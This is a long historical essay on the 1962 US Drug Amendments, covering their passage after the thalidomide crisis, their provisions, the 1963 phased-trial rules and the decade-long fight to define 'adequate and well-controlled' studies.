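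The Senate passed the bill unanimously on August 23, after adding two amendments from the floor. The newspaper report *Senate Approves Drug Safety Bill; Vote Unanimous* calls the result a victory for Kefauver but records that he failed in his last attempt to lower prices. In the House, Representative Arthur Younger of California tried and failed to remove the advertising provisions, and the House passed its own version on September 27. A conference committee reconciled the two versions. Kefauver told the Senate on October 3 that future students of the bill's history "may be forgiven if they become somewhat confused". The House adopted the final text the next day by 347 votes to 0, as Voteview's *Key Vote 87th Congress* records. Kennedy signed it on October 10, 87 days after Mintz's article. The bill had already been in Congress for fifteen months when the article appeared.

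### Before and after the news

The table compares the main proposals as they stood before Mintz's article with what Congress finally did.

| Proposal | Before July 15, 1962 | In the law of October 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of efficacy | Part of Kefauver's bill; HEW agreed from the start | Kept, with a late compromise on the kind of studies required |
| Withdrawal of drugs that do not work | Kennedy asked for it in April | Adopted |
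| Control of drug advertising | Kefauver proposed it; HEW agreed apart from details | Kept, despite Younger's attempt to remove it |
| Generic names | Kefauver and the administration both favoured them | Adopted for labels and advertisements |
| Manufacturing standards | Kefauver proposed licences for manufacturers; Cohen worked on a substitute | Adopted as "good manufacturing practice" |
| FDA control of drug trials | Part of Kefauver's 1961 bill | Strengthened after the news |
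| Patients' consent to experimental drugs | Not in the bill | Added after the news |
| Limits on patents and prices | Part of Kefauver's bill; the subcommittee removed most of them by April | Dropped |

Most of what passed dated from the spring or earlier. Cohen said that there was never any disagreement about efficacy and that the real fight was over patents. He and the same small group prepared the president's seven August amendments, which they had largely worked on before.

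In his August letter, which does not mention thalidomide, Kennedy asked for assurance that any drug on the market is "safe and effective for its intended use" and that promotional material "tells the full story", including the bad effects. He had used these phrases in his March message, four months before the news broke.

Cohen was proudest of the rule on manufacturing. He had read about the 1938 Act and discussed its history with George Larrick, the FDA's commissioner. They concluded that Congress made substantial changes to the drug laws only every couple of decades, so Cohen looked for a provision that would still matter in twenty or thirty years, when some other drug would be causing trouble. He settled on good manufacturing practice, meaning standards for how a factory makes a drug and checks its quality. This replaced Kefauver's plan to license manufacturers, and the industry did not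 object. The rule would not have prevented the thalidomide birth defects, which nobody has blamed on careless manufacturing.

The bill Kennedy signed, S. 1552, was the same bill Kefauver had introduced in April 1961, and most of its main provisions dealt with problems that came up in the hearings. According to the FDA's anniversary article, Kefauver reintroduced his legislation with provisions the agency had drafted specifically to prevent another thalidomide, but that is true of part of the law at most.

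### Would the law have passed anyway?

Most people at the time thought the law passed because of thalidomide. Time's *Medicine* (1962), written the week after the signing, attributed it to national shock and to panic that the same thing might happen in America, and expressly denied that Kefauver's three-year investigation was responsible. McFadyen thought there would probably have been no legislation without the tragedy. Kelsey remembered that the fighting over the drug laws "suddenly melted away".

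Carpenter disagrees, and thinks observers have mistaken disasters for the cause of drug laws because the two came together. In his account, the FDA and its allies in Congress were the main force behind the 1938 and 1962 laws. They had sought more power for years and shaped the public story of each disaster to get it. He also argues that FDA reviewers were already judging efficacy in the 1950s, so the 1962 law partly codified existing practice.

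Other records support Goodrich's point that reviewers were judging efficacy before 1962. Besides treating worthless drugs for deadly diseases as unsafe, the FDA was openly certifying the efficacy of some antibiotics by 1956, according to the Sixth Circuit. The drug in that case was Upjohn's Panalba, a combination of two antibiotics that the FDA certified as safe and effective in 1956. But in the late 1960s thirty experts unanimously found the combination ineffective, and no adequate controlled study supported it. Before 1962, reviewers often relied on the sort of evidence that Goodrich described, and they lacked clear authority to demand anything better.

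Carpenter's claim about who drove the reform is harder to reconcile with Cohen's recollections. Cohen said that the FDA was largely absent from the bargaining over the bill, and that Larrick deliberately left the politics to the department. The accounts may differ because Cohen saw the negotiations but not the years of work that went into the FDA's drafts. On the available evidence, the agency supplied expertise and much of the text, while Kefauver's staff supplied the strategy, including the leak. Carpenter's phrase about the FDA "and its allies" is accurate if it mainly credits the allies.

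The two views differ on what would have happened if the *Post* had never run the story. If the disaster was responsible for the law, S. 1552 would have failed when Congress adjourned, or at best passed in its weak July form, and Congress would not have passed stronger rules until the next scandal. If the FDA and its allies were responsible, they would have found another opportunity to get the law passed within a few years, and reviewers would meanwhile have kept demanding more evidence of efficacy under the old Act.

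Neither prediction can be checked directly, but the state of the bill in July gives some guidance. A version had reached the Senate floor, its opponents had helped to write it, and the companies were not fighting the principle that drugs should work. A law with a mild efficacy requirement therefore seems quite possible by the mid-1960s, but a strong one seems much less likely. Kefauver died in August 1963, so the bill would soon have lost its champion, and the administration had learned that spring that it did not have the votes. The clearest effect of the news was to strengthen the bill. In August 1962, Eastland's committee restored much of what it had bargained away in June, and no senator or representative voted against the result.

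So Congress would not have passed this particular law without the crisis, though it might have adopted efficacy review in some form without one. A single case cannot show that Congress adopts strong licensing only after a disaster.

The crisis changed which of the waiting proposals could pass. Cohen said that Congress might just as easily have passed a bill "saying 'We're against thalidomide.'" It passed the 1962 amendments because Kefauver, HEW and the FDA had a bill ready after three years of hearings and bargaining.

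But being ready did not guarantee that a provision would pass. The provisions on patents and prices were older than most of the others and closer to what Kefauver cared about, yet they failed. On August 23, amid the same public alarm, senators unanimously approved his rules on safety and efficacy but rejected his attempt to lower prices. Public fear of dangerous drugs gave them a reason to tighten the FDA's controls, but not to make antibiotics cheaper. The bill had begun as an antitrust senator's attack on drug prices, and *Orphans in the Market* fairly describes the final bill as a significantly revised version that put safety and efficacy first.

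### The rules on experimental drugs

The provisions on drug trials are the ones most likely to have resulted from thalidomide. Many of the patients who took Merrell's samples did not know that the drug was experimental, and the FDA found that many of the doctors it questioned had been confused about this too.

Junod traces two provisions directly to these discoveries. Doctors had passed thalidomide to other investigators, so Congress required investigators to supervise their trials personally and to agree not to share the drug in this way. Senator Jacob Javits of New York, who was troubled that so many people had taken thalidomide unknowingly, sponsored the requirement that patients give informed consent. The Senate also voted in August to let the government require animal tests before a drug was given to people.

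These are real exceptions, and the consent clause did not come from the inquiry into prices. But Kefauver's 1961 bill would already have given the FDA more control over trials, and Lasagna had complained at the hearings about companies that skipped animal tests and tried their drugs on people first. The FDA could also act without a new law, because the 1938 Act let it write rules for investigational drugs. It had barely used this power, but Junod notes that it began to tighten those rules before the 1962 law passed. Thalidomide mostly added detail about how a trial could go wrong, and a reason to put patients' consent into the statute.

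## What the law required and whether it addressed thalidomide

The law that Kennedy signed, officially the *Drug Amendments of 1962*, is seventeen pages long and does not mention pregnancy or birth defects. Congress wrote it as a list of changes to the 1938 Act, so comparing the two texts shows what was new. It gave most of the powers to the secretary of HEW, but in practice the FDA used them.

### Approval and proof of efficacy

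The FDA's silence no longer counted as permission, so a company needed explicit approval. Within 180 days of filing, the FDA had to approve the application or offer the company a hearing, unless the two sides agreed on more time. If the FDA missed the deadline, the drug stayed off the market. Justia's *2016 US Code* (2016) still includes the approval requirement.

Congress kept the four old grounds for refusing a drug, almost word for word, and added two. The FDA now had to refuse a drug if its label was false or misleading in any respect, or if there was no "substantial evidence" that it would have the effect claimed on the label.

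In law, "substantial evidence" already meant the fairly modest support that courts require for an agency's findings of fact. Congress defined it more strictly for drugs, as "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations", by experts qualified to evaluate the drug's effectiveness. The studies had to allow such experts to conclude "fairly and responsibly" that the drug would do what its label claimed, so a letter from a satisfied doctor was no longer enough.

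A weak drug could meet the standard if its maker claimed little for it, and the maker did not have to show that it was better than existing drugs. The experts did not all have to agree. Congress left the FDA to define a "well-controlled" study.

For safety, the company still had to provide "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable", the wording of 1938. The thalidomide disaster was entirely about safety, but Congress described the required proof of efficacy in detail and left the safety requirement unchanged.

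### Trials and drugs already on sale

The 1938 Act had dealt with experimental drugs in a single sentence. Congress now listed conditions that the FDA could impose before a company sent out an unapproved drug. The FDA could require the company to submit animal tests "adequate to justify the proposed clinical testing", and to keep records of the results and report them to the agency. It could also require each investigator to sign an agreement to supervise the patients and not to pass the drug on.

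The FDA could choose whether to impose these conditions, so patient consent was the only compulsory safeguard. Doctors running a trial had to certify to the company that they would tell patients the drug was experimental and obtain their consent. The law made a wide exception, letting doctors skip this where they thought it "not feasible" or against the patient's interests. Congress did not require doctors to explain the risks.

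Once a drug was on sale, the company had to keep records of what doctors and patients reported about it and send the FDA the reports its rules required. The FDA could withdraw an approval if new evidence meant the drug was no longer shown to be safe, or if there was no substantial evidence that it worked. Before 1962, the agency generally had to show that the drug was unsafe. If the secretary found an "imminent hazard" to public health, he could suspend a drug at once and hold the hearing afterwards. He could not delegate that decision.

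The law now treated a drug as adulterated if the factory's methods fell short of current good manufacturing practice, even if nobody could find a defect in the drug itself. Inspectors could read the files of prescription-drug makers, including shipping records but not prices. Advertisements for prescription drugs had to include a brief summary of side effects, effectiveness and the conditions in which patients should not take the drug. The FDA could not require advance approval of an advertisement except in extraordinary circumstances.

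The efficacy and approval rules applied to new drugs from the day Kennedy signed the amendments. The provisions on trials and records, which were more relevant to thalidomide, did not take effect until May 1963.

### The provisions applied to thalidomide

Thalidomide did limited harm in the United States but could have done much more if pharmacies had sold it. A provision of the law could reduce one of these harms without reducing the other.

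| Provision | Would it have reduced the harm? |
|---|---|
| Approval before sale | Slightly. The FDA had already kept Kevadon off the market, but one missed deadline would have released it |
| Proof of efficacy | Only by delay. Merrell's evidence was too weak, but it could have run better trials |
| Withdrawal and emergency suspension | Yes, if Kevadon had gone on sale |
| Controls on trials | Yes, for some of the Americans who received samples |
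| Patient consent | Probably for a few patients who would have refused |
| Adverse-event records | Yes for nerve damage, possibly for birth defects |
| Manufacturing standards | No |
| Advertising rules | Very little, because Merrell relied on salesmen and samples |

The emergency power would have mattered most if the FDA had approved Kevadon by the autumn of 1961. Under the old law, the FDA would have had to give notice and hold a hearing before stopping sales. Merrell might well have fought the action, since Kelsey writes in her FDA memoir that the company hoped for months that the German findings were wrong. Even with the emergency power, the secretary would have had to act on a suspicion that some experts did not share. Kim and Scialli report in *Thalidomide* (2011) that Josef Warkany, a founder of the Teratology Society, still doubted in April 1962 that thalidomide had caused the birth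 defects.

The duty to report side effects addressed the kind of serious failure that had occurred in Germany. Grünenthal's representatives had been hearing since April 1959 of patients with cold hands and feet, tingling and giddiness. When a neurologist named Voss raised three cases of nerve damage that October, the company replied that it knew of no such side effects. *The History of Thalidomide* (2002), which recounts this exchange, gives a count of at least 1,300 nerve-damage cases by the end of May 1961. Under the 1962 law, a company that deliberately kept such reports from the FDA could have lost its approval for the drug.

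Birth defects were harder to report because somebody first had to connect them with the drug. The James Lind Library's *Thalidomide an unanticipated adverse effect* explains that doctors noticed the defects thalidomide caused because they were so rare and visible. Even then, companies could be slow to pass on a warning. McBride delivered three babies with similar deformities between May 4 and June 8, 1961, persuaded his hospital to stop using thalidomide on June 13, and told Distillers' Australian representatives. *The History of Thalidomide* reports that Distillers heard from those representatives on November 21. A duty to report might have saved several of those months, but the American law applied only to companies selling drugs in the United States. The law would have helped Americans only if Distillers or Grünenthal had told Merrell.

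The advertising rules addressed another abuse. The New York Review of Books recounts that *The Lancet* carried an advertisement in November 1958 claiming that thalidomide had "no known toxicity". After 1962, an American advertisement making this claim would have been illegal once the company knew that the drug damaged nerves. It could still have omitted the birth defects, because nobody knew of them yet. The rules also covered only printed matter, not what a salesman told a doctor.

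### The argument that the law missed its target

Hooper and Henderson argue that Congress responded to a safety failure by passing an efficacy law. Thalidomide calmed people, helped them sleep and relieved morning sickness, as its makers claimed. The FDA had been able to refuse unsafe drugs since 1938, so they believe it already had the power it needed and that Kefauver used the disaster to pass a bill almost unrelated to it. They also know of no published study showing that drugs have become safer since.

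The drug researchers William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards thought in 2007 that the new law would not have kept thalidomide off the American market. Laboratories did not commonly use the rodent strain that would have revealed the birth defects, and a drug application of average size might have included too few affected babies for anyone to notice.

*Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise*, published in January 2026, calls the amendments an example of "crisis-driven regulatory panic" and objects that thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice. But the article wrongly says that the law required drugs to be shown effective before clinical trials. The law required substantial evidence of effectiveness, which had to include clinical trials.

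Hooper and Henderson are right that thalidomide worked as a sedative, but Merrell's testimonials did not prove this to the 1962 standard, and the German evidence was no better. *The History of Thalidomide* describes an early report on 300 patients with no placebo group, and none of the trials before the German launch was double-blind (a design in which neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the drug). The efficacy rule would therefore have delayed Kevadon.

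The requirement to prove that a drug works would probably not have stopped thalidomide. A company can test a sleeping pill against a placebo fairly quickly, and a successful trial would not have shown what the drug did to a fetus.

Whether a small study would have included an affected baby depends on when the mothers took the drug. McBride reported severe abnormalities in almost 20 percent of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide during pregnancy, compared with about 1.5 percent normally. At that rate, a study of twenty pregnancies would have had a 99 percent chance of including at least one affected baby. But in the United States, the FDA counted 624 pregnant patients and traced about ten affected births to the samples, or 1.6 percent. At that rate, the chance falls to about 28 percent.

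The FDA surely missed some cases, but timing probably explains much of the gap. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015) reports that the drug does its damage between about the 20th and the 36th day after fertilisation, when many women don't yet know they are pregnant. Even a small study of women who took thalidomide in those early weeks would have had a good chance of exposing the danger, but the 1962 law did not require one.

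### Whether animal tests would have found the defects

Nobody tested thalidomide on pregnant animals before doctors gave it to pregnant women. *The History of Thalidomide* concludes that more extensive animal tests could have avoided the disaster. Its best evidence is the work of George Somers, the chief pharmacologist at Distillers, who began testing pregnant animals after the drug's withdrawal in November 1961. By April 28, 1962, he had published a report of rabbits born with shortened front legs.

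Scientists in the 1950s could already test a new drug by breeding animals that were given it. In a 1954 paper on the sedative meprobamate, Berger described feeding the drug to rats, mating them in the twelfth week and examining the newborns.

*Are animal models predictive for humans?*, an article by critics of animal testing, disputes that such tests could have predicted the defects. Researchers later tried thalidomide on about ten strains of rats, fifteen strains of mice, eleven breeds of rabbits and many other animals, and found malformations only occasionally. The critics argue that nobody could have known beforehand which species' results would apply to humans. They also object that the affected animals received 25 to 150 times the human dose.

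The evidence from mice supports them. In *Tumour-incidence in progeny of thalidomide-treated mice*, a 1960s experiment, researchers injected female mice daily from before mating until they gave birth, and none of the females had malformed young. *Beyond Body Weight*, a July 2026 review, attributes much of the difference between species to cereblon, a protein that thalidomide binds and whose structure varies by species.

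The evidence from rats is less clear. Their fetuses more often died and disappeared in the womb than survived with deformities, so a test might have shown small litters and no obvious malformations. A careful pharmacologist could have taken the small litters as a warning, but a less experienced one might have missed it. Warkany's doubts in 1962 rested partly on negative results in rats.

The objection about dose is weaker. Animals absorb thalidomide poorly, as the FDA's pharmacologist had suspected when he reviewed Merrell's file. When Somers measured the drug in rabbits' blood, a dose of 150 milligrams per kilogram of body weight produced a peak concentration only three times that in people taking normal doses. He later produced the same deformities with a fifth of that dose.

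A regulator can also require tests in two species and treat damage in either as a reason to ask for more evidence, without knowing which animal resembles humans best. This will sometimes hold up a harmless drug, since almost any chemical can damage a fetus in some species at some dose. Delaying a sleeping pill would have done little harm, because other sleeping pills were already available.

Tests in rabbits would probably have revealed the danger, while tests in mice would probably have missed it. The 1962 law let the FDA demand "adequate" animal tests but did not specify a species, and nobody had then settled whether "adequate" included tests in pregnant rabbits. Kim and Scialli trace systematic testing for reproductive harm to protocols that the FDA laid down in 1966. Companies now normally test for harm to the fetus in two species, one of which is not a rodent. The law helped by giving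 the FDA clear authority to require such tests, but the agency learned which tests to require from thalidomide itself.

### How far the law's defenders can answer

One defence of the efficacy rule is that nobody can judge a drug's risks without knowing its benefits. Merrell's case for Kevadon illustrates this. In April 1961 the company argued that thalidomide was safer than barbiturates because people could not kill themselves with it. Kelsey saw some truth in this but did not think it outweighed the dangers or the unknowns.

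The drug's later history supports the same defence. Kim and Scialli recount that the FDA approved thalidomide for leprosy in 1998 and later for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The danger to a fetus was the same as in 1961, but now it was known and the benefit was large. Women taking the drug had to have regular pregnancy tests and use two forms of contraception, and doctors could prescribe only four weeks' supply at a time.

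This is a good reason to have an efficacy rule, but it does not show that the rule addressed thalidomide. Reviewers can weigh a drug's benefits only against known risks. In 1961 an honest reviewer would have weighed some nerve damage against the benefits of a useful sedative that was hard to overdose on, and might have approved it with a warning.

Defenders also point out that a longer review allows more time for reports of harm to come in from abroad. The dates give this argument limited support. Merrell applied in September 1960, so 180 days would have run out in March 1961, almost nine months before the reports from Germany. If Merrell had then insisted on a decision, the FDA could have offered a hearing, which might have started as late as July. The final order could have taken until the autumn or later, and the drug would have stayed off the market throughout.

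The FDA had already achieved the same delay under the old law, so the new procedure mainly protected that delay against a reviewer's lapse. The efficacy rule might have added more time, because Merrell would have needed proper trials before applying. But if a drug were sold first in the United States, there would be no foreign victims to learn from, and a long review would not by itself reveal any harm.

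The better answer to Hooper and Henderson is that the law directly addressed Merrell's trial samples, which accounted for most of the American cases in the FDA's count. Their article does not discuss the trials. Congress did not limit the number of doctors in a trial, so Merrell could still have recruited more than a thousand. But it would have needed a signed agreement from each of them, and its salesmen could not have told them that records hardly mattered.

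The FDA's new regulations of 1963 also required companies to give it the investigators' names. With those names, the FDA could have made sure that every investigator heard the news from Germany in December 1961, when Merrell wrote to only 37. That would have protected women who had not yet taken the tablets, though not those already harmed. Better records would also have helped the survivors who still cannot prove what their mothers took. The rules could have done nothing for the seven or so children whose mothers got the drug abroad, and little for the woman whose father gave her his own tablets.

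On this evidence, the law addressed the harm that thalidomide did in the United States better than Hooper and Henderson allow, but it was less suited to preventing the much larger harm that the drug threatened. To prevent that, somebody had to discover the birth defects before approval, and the controls on trials gave at least a chance of this. Kelsey recalled that, according to FDA records, one of Merrell's investigators had delivered deformed babies. The 1963 regulations required a company to tell the FDA at once about any alarming side effect, but the doctor would first have had to suspect the drug.

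The rules also depended on companies following them and on the FDA checking that they did. Kelsey, who after 1962 ran the branch that reviewed experimental drugs, recalled the same problem with DMSO, a solvent that companies were testing as a medicine. Companies sent it to many investigators with little control, and the FDA again learned afterwards who had received it.

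## How phased trials and the efficacy standard were put in place

The FDA wrote the three phases of human drug trials into regulations it issued on January 8, 1963, ninety days after Kennedy signed the 1962 law. The law does not mention phases, but it allowed the FDA to set conditions for testing unapproved drugs. The FDA took the design of the phases largely from medical researchers. In 1978, the agency explained that many of its rules on drug research date from 1963 and rest on the 1962 law.

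### Where the three phases came from

On August 10, 1962, less than four weeks after Mintz's article, the FDA proposed new rules for experimental drugs under the 1938 Act. Junod quotes the main requirement: before testing a drug on people, a company would have to submit reports of earlier tests, including tests on animals, "adequate to justify proposed clinical testing". The law that Congress passed two months later used almost the same words.

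When Congress let the FDA demand personal supervision in 1962, it revived an idea that the agency had already put in writing. In December 1938 the FDA had told companies to get a signed statement from every investigator confirming that he had adequate facilities and that only he, or people under his direction, would use the drug. This had done little to restrain Merrell's salesmen.

The bigger change in 1963 was that a company had to tell the FDA about a trial before starting it. The company did this by filing a "notice of claimed investigational exemption for a new drug", which claimed an exemption from the ban on shipping unapproved drugs. The FDA shortened the name to IND, for investigational new drug, to match NDA. An IND describes the drug's chemistry and manufacture, its effects on animals, the first planned human study, and the people who will run it.

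Researchers worried that the rules would interfere with their work. *Testing Drugs*, an October 1962 editorial in the Harvard Crimson, praised the FDA for promising the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, that it would not hinder qualified investigators. MacFarlan reported for the Associated Press, in *FDA To Use New Authority*, that the FDA would begin using its new powers on February 7, 1963.

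Medical researchers had been working out how to test drugs in stages since the 1940s. After the war, the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill tested streptomycin, a new antibiotic, against tuberculosis. There was not enough of the drug for everyone, which justified assigning patients at random to receive it or go without. Random assignment stopped doctors from picking their healthier patients for treatment. Hill published the results in 1948. Junod writes that Hill and North American colleagues, including Harry Gold at Cornell, then began to specify the stages a drug should pass through. FDA scientists had published their own advice on trial design in 1944, with a disclaimer that it was "a pattern, and not a regulation".

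Cancer researchers also contributed. *Targeting the American Market for Medicines, ca. 1950s–1970s* describes how the American government's chemotherapy programme combined a search for new drugs with large trials to evaluate them. Williams and Carter (1978) wrote in *Management of trials in the development of cancer chemotherapy* that cancer drugs "classically" went through Phases I, II and III. Because their article appeared fifteen years after the FDA's regulations, it does not show who used the labels first. The stages that Hill and Gold described are better evidence that the FDA borrowed its phases.

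### What happens in each phase

FDLI (2021) and Junod give similar figures for the size of modern trials, which the table combines.

| Phase | Usual participants | What the company wants to learn | What it needs before going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 80 people, often healthy volunteers | How the body handles the drug, and which side effects appear at which dose | A tolerable dose, and enough knowledge to design a controlled trial |
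| 2 | 100 to 300 patients | Whether the drug works for a particular illness, and its short-term risks | Some evidence that it works, and a dose worth testing further |
| 3 | Several hundred to several thousand patients | Whether the benefits outweigh the risks in a broader group | Evidence strong enough for an application to sell the drug |

The number of people in each trial phase varies a good deal between kinds of drug. For antimicrobial drugs in the 1980s, the National Academies reported 100 to 300 people in Phase 1, up to 1,000 in Phase 2 and up to 3,000 in Phase 3, and said the whole sequence took four to seven years.

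Lemke explains that a company taking a drug through the three phases of trials needs the FDA's approval only twice, before it first tests the drug on people and before it sells it. In between, the company decides whether to continue, and the FDA can stop it with an order called a clinical hold. Under the FDA's *Proposed New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* (1983), the agency would stop a Phase 1 trial only if it posed an unreasonable and significant risk to the volunteers. In later phases, it could also stop a trial whose design was too poor to produce valid evidence.

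A company that has invented a sleeping pill first gives it to animals for between a week and three months, depending on how long people will take it in the first trials. It then files an investigational new drug application (IND) and can begin the trial if the FDA doesn't object within thirty days. Before 1962, a company could also start selling a drug if the FDA didn't object, but selling one now requires the agency's explicit approval.

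To test a new sleeping pill, a company might begin Phase 1 by giving forty healthy volunteers gradually increasing doses, until it knows how much makes them sleepy and how much makes them ill. In Phase 2, 100 people with insomnia get the pill and another 100 get a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors know which. If 55 of those on the pill sleep better, and so do 40 of those on the placebo, the comparison suggests that the pill helped about 15. A doctor who had just handed out samples would have seen 55 patients in 100 improve and credited the pill with all of them.

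Even that difference of fifteen could be due to luck. A useless pill would produce a gap that large, in either direction, in about four of every hundred trials. So in Phase 3 the company recruits 2,000 patients and again gives half the pill. If 55 percent still improve on the pill and 40 percent on the placebo, luck is no longer a plausible explanation.

The company also needs the larger trial to find rarer side effects. If a side effect affects one user in 1,000, the chance of seeing at least one case among *n* users is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is 4 percent for the forty volunteers in Phase 1, about 10 percent for the hundred patients on the pill in Phase 2, and 63 percent for the thousand in Phase 3. So there is still a good chance that nobody will notice the side effect until the pill is on sale.

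The FDA estimated in 1983 that only 20 percent of new chemical entities (drugs whose active molecule nobody has sold before) got from an IND to an application for sale. It gave this as a reason to concentrate on safety in Phase 1 and leave detailed arguments about trial design until a drug had shown some promise.

### Defining "adequate and well-controlled"

The phases set a sequence of trials but did not settle how good the evidence had to be. Congress had asked for "adequate and well-controlled investigations", a phrase from a last-minute compromise with the industry. According to Richard Harris's 1964 account, which Junod cites, the companies did not fully understand what they were agreeing to. The health department's lawyer did, and remarked that the wording "gives us all kinds of power".

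For several years the FDA gave companies little help in meeting the requirement. Companies learned what counted as adequate mainly from the agency's letters explaining its rejections. Officials limited their help on purpose because they feared that a reviewer who had helped design a trial could not judge its results neutrally.

Companies and doctors resented the new rules. Louis Lasagna, who had complained about bad drug trials at Kefauver's hearings, became a critic of the new system. In *Regulation and Drug Development*, he and Wardell objected that the FDA had wide latitude to interpret the law and announced its rules in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, which few scientists read. They also thought officials could get their way on disputed points by hinting that a company's other applications might suffer. But they conceded that the rules had largely stopped drugs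 from being given to people after only skimpy animal tests.

The drugs already on sale eventually led the FDA to define what counted as proof that a drug worked. Between 1938 and 1962, more than 3,000 prescription drugs were approved on safety alone, according to Linda Bren's FDA article on the history of clinical trials. Congress gave their makers two years before the FDA could withdraw a drug solely for lack of proof that it worked. In 1966 the agency hired the National Academy of Sciences, through its research council, to review them all. The Academy set up thirty expert panels, which rated every claim made for each drug on a scale from "effective" to "ineffective", with a separate rating for combinations in which one ingredient added nothing.

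The FDA eventually withdrew more than 1,100 products, about a third of the total. Many of them had never been tested in a good trial. Robert Temple, who joined the FDA in 1972 and reviewed many of the old studies, called most of them "inadequate beyond belief". In this first major test of the efficacy standard, the expert panels still relied partly on their members' opinions and personal experience.

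The work went slowly because the FDA had to act on each report separately. In July 1972 it was still publishing evaluations product by product, including one for an injection combining the painkiller meperidine with promethazine, a sedating antihistamine (Federal Register, 1972).

### Panalba and the courts

The hardest fight was over Panalba, an Upjohn antibiotic combination that the Academy's experts had rejected. One of its two ingredients, novobiocin, often caused rashes and liver trouble, so patients took a risk for no proven benefit. But Upjohn told the Sixth Circuit that 23,000 doctors prescribed Panalba regularly, and that Panalba and two related products brought in more than $30 million a year, over 12 percent of the company's drug sales.

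In December 1968 the FDA announced that it meant to take the drugs off the market. It gave Upjohn thirty days to respond and later another 120. The company sent documents and letters from doctors. The FDA ordered their removal in May 1969, but in July a federal judge in Michigan blocked the order until the agency had dealt with Upjohn's objections.

The FDA now faced the prospect of similar fights over hundreds of other drugs. To avoid them, it published rules, supported by its commissioner, Herbert Ley, that defined an adequate and well-controlled study for the first time. The rules were published on September 19, 1969, the same day as the final order against Panalba. To get a hearing, a company first had to show that it had evidence from such studies. Junod writes that it also needed positive results from at least two clinical studies.

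People credit William Beaver, a pharmacologist at Georgetown University, with drafting the definition, which was less rigid than its reputation. A company could compare its drug with a placebo, another treatment, or no treatment. It could also use historical controls, which are records of earlier patients who had not taken the drug. These can be good enough when a disease runs a very predictable course. But the FDA would no longer accept studies without a comparison.

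The drug makers' trade association sued in Delaware. The court ruled that the FDA should have asked for public comments before issuing its definition, and the agency reissued it in May 1970. Upjohn had meanwhile appealed to the Sixth Circuit with 54 documents, many of them testimonials. It also argued that Panalba must work because doctors had prescribed more than 750 million doses since 1957. The court upheld the FDA in 1970, finding that the agency's definition correctly explained what Congress had "plainly written", although the FDA had taken almost seven years to spell it out.

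The Supreme Court settled most of the remaining questions on June 18, 1973, in four cases decided together. The best known is *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc* (1973). The justices accepted the FDA's definition and agreed that the agency could refuse a hearing to a company whose evidence clearly fell short. But they held that Hynson had submitted enough evidence to warrant a hearing. This limited the agency, which by the end of 1971 had disposed of dozens of hearing requests without finding any of them justified.

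A companion case concerned pills made from citrus peel, which USV Pharmaceutical sold for complaints ranging from bleeding to ulcerative colitis. One of the Academy's panels had found no proof that the pills were effective for any use. USV relied on a clause in the 1962 law that exempted some older products from the efficacy requirement. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the exemption covered only drugs that had never been subject to the new-drug rules. It did not cover copies of approved drugs, even if another company made them. Otherwise the FDA could have removed an ineffective drug from the market but not its copies.

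### Why the standard took a decade

The thalidomide crisis led to new legal authority within months, but the efficacy standard took much longer to put in place. It had no written definition until 1969, and the Supreme Court did not rule on it until 1973, almost eleven years after Kennedy signed the law.

Some of this delay was unnecessary. The FDA did not commission the review of old drugs until 1966, and the lawsuits added several years. From October 1962, makers of new drugs already had to satisfy the FDA's reviewers that their drugs worked, even though the test had not been clearly defined. It took a decade to turn the reviewers' judgement into a written rule that could survive in court.

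The FDA and drug companies also needed time to learn what a good trial required. When the law passed, NIH and the Veterans Administration, which ran hospitals for former soldiers, knew more about good clinical trials than the FDA did. Temple recalled that even in the early 1970s companies often submitted trials with no written protocol, and almost never with a statistical plan. The review of old drugs showed the FDA's staff what could go wrong in a trial.

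Companies could learn to run controlled trials because others already knew how. By 1962 researchers had been running randomised trials for well over a decade. One expert estimated in 1951 that 45 percent of clinical trials had no control group, so more than half had one. The Academy could find enough specialists for thirty panels, and the FDA already had reviewers, lawyers and files on every drug it had cleared since 1938. If Congress had put the words "well-controlled" into the 1938 Act, companies would have had far fewer examples to follow.

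But good methods were spreading slowly on their own. Fourteen years after Hill published his results, drug companies were still sending testimonials to the FDA. Temple thinks requiring controlled studies "changed all of medical science". He spent his career enforcing the requirement, so he is not neutral, but the contrast between Merrell's file on thalidomide and a modern application supports his view.

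### Later changes to the standard

The FDA kept adding to the definition as it found new flaws in companies' trials. Bren describes a trial from 1980 in which about 1,600 people took either Anturane or a placebo after a heart attack. The company reported that the drug prevented sudden death, but it had left out nine patients who died, eight of whom had been taking Anturane. It excluded three of them because their unused pills were found in their rooms after they died. When the FDA counted these patients, there was no evidence of a benefit. The FDA now requires companies to account for everyone who enters a trial, including those who drop out or die.

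In the 1970s the agency also began meeting some companies at the end of Phase 2. In 1983, as part of a general rewrite of the 1963 rules, it proposed offering all companies such a meeting, so that they and the agency could agree on the main trials before anyone paid for them. The current regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application* (1987), date from March 1987.

Thalidomide had put pressure on the FDA to be more cautious, but AIDS patients were dying before companies could finish their trials, and activists demanded earlier access to experimental drugs. In 1991 the FDA approved didanosine, its second AIDS drug, because the drug raised the number of certain immune cells in patients' blood, before anyone had shown that it helped patients live longer. The cell count was a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the benefit patients care about.

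In 1992 the FDA turned this into a general procedure, accelerated approval, for serious and life-threatening illnesses. The surrogate must be "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must complete trials after approval to confirm that benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if the trials fail. So a crisis can loosen licensing as well as tighten it. Thalidomide's victims had needed protection from a drug, whereas people with AIDS needed drugs that did not yet exist or that they could not legally buy.

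The FDA also had to decide how many trials were enough. It traditionally looked for two, partly because Congress wrote "investigations" in the plural. A second trial also makes it less likely that a useless drug will pass by chance. By convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than one time in twenty. Half of those chance results would favour the placebo, so a useless drug has about one chance in forty of looking beneficial in one trial and about one in 1,600 of doing so in two. A second trial run by different doctors can also expose mistakes that aren't due to chance.

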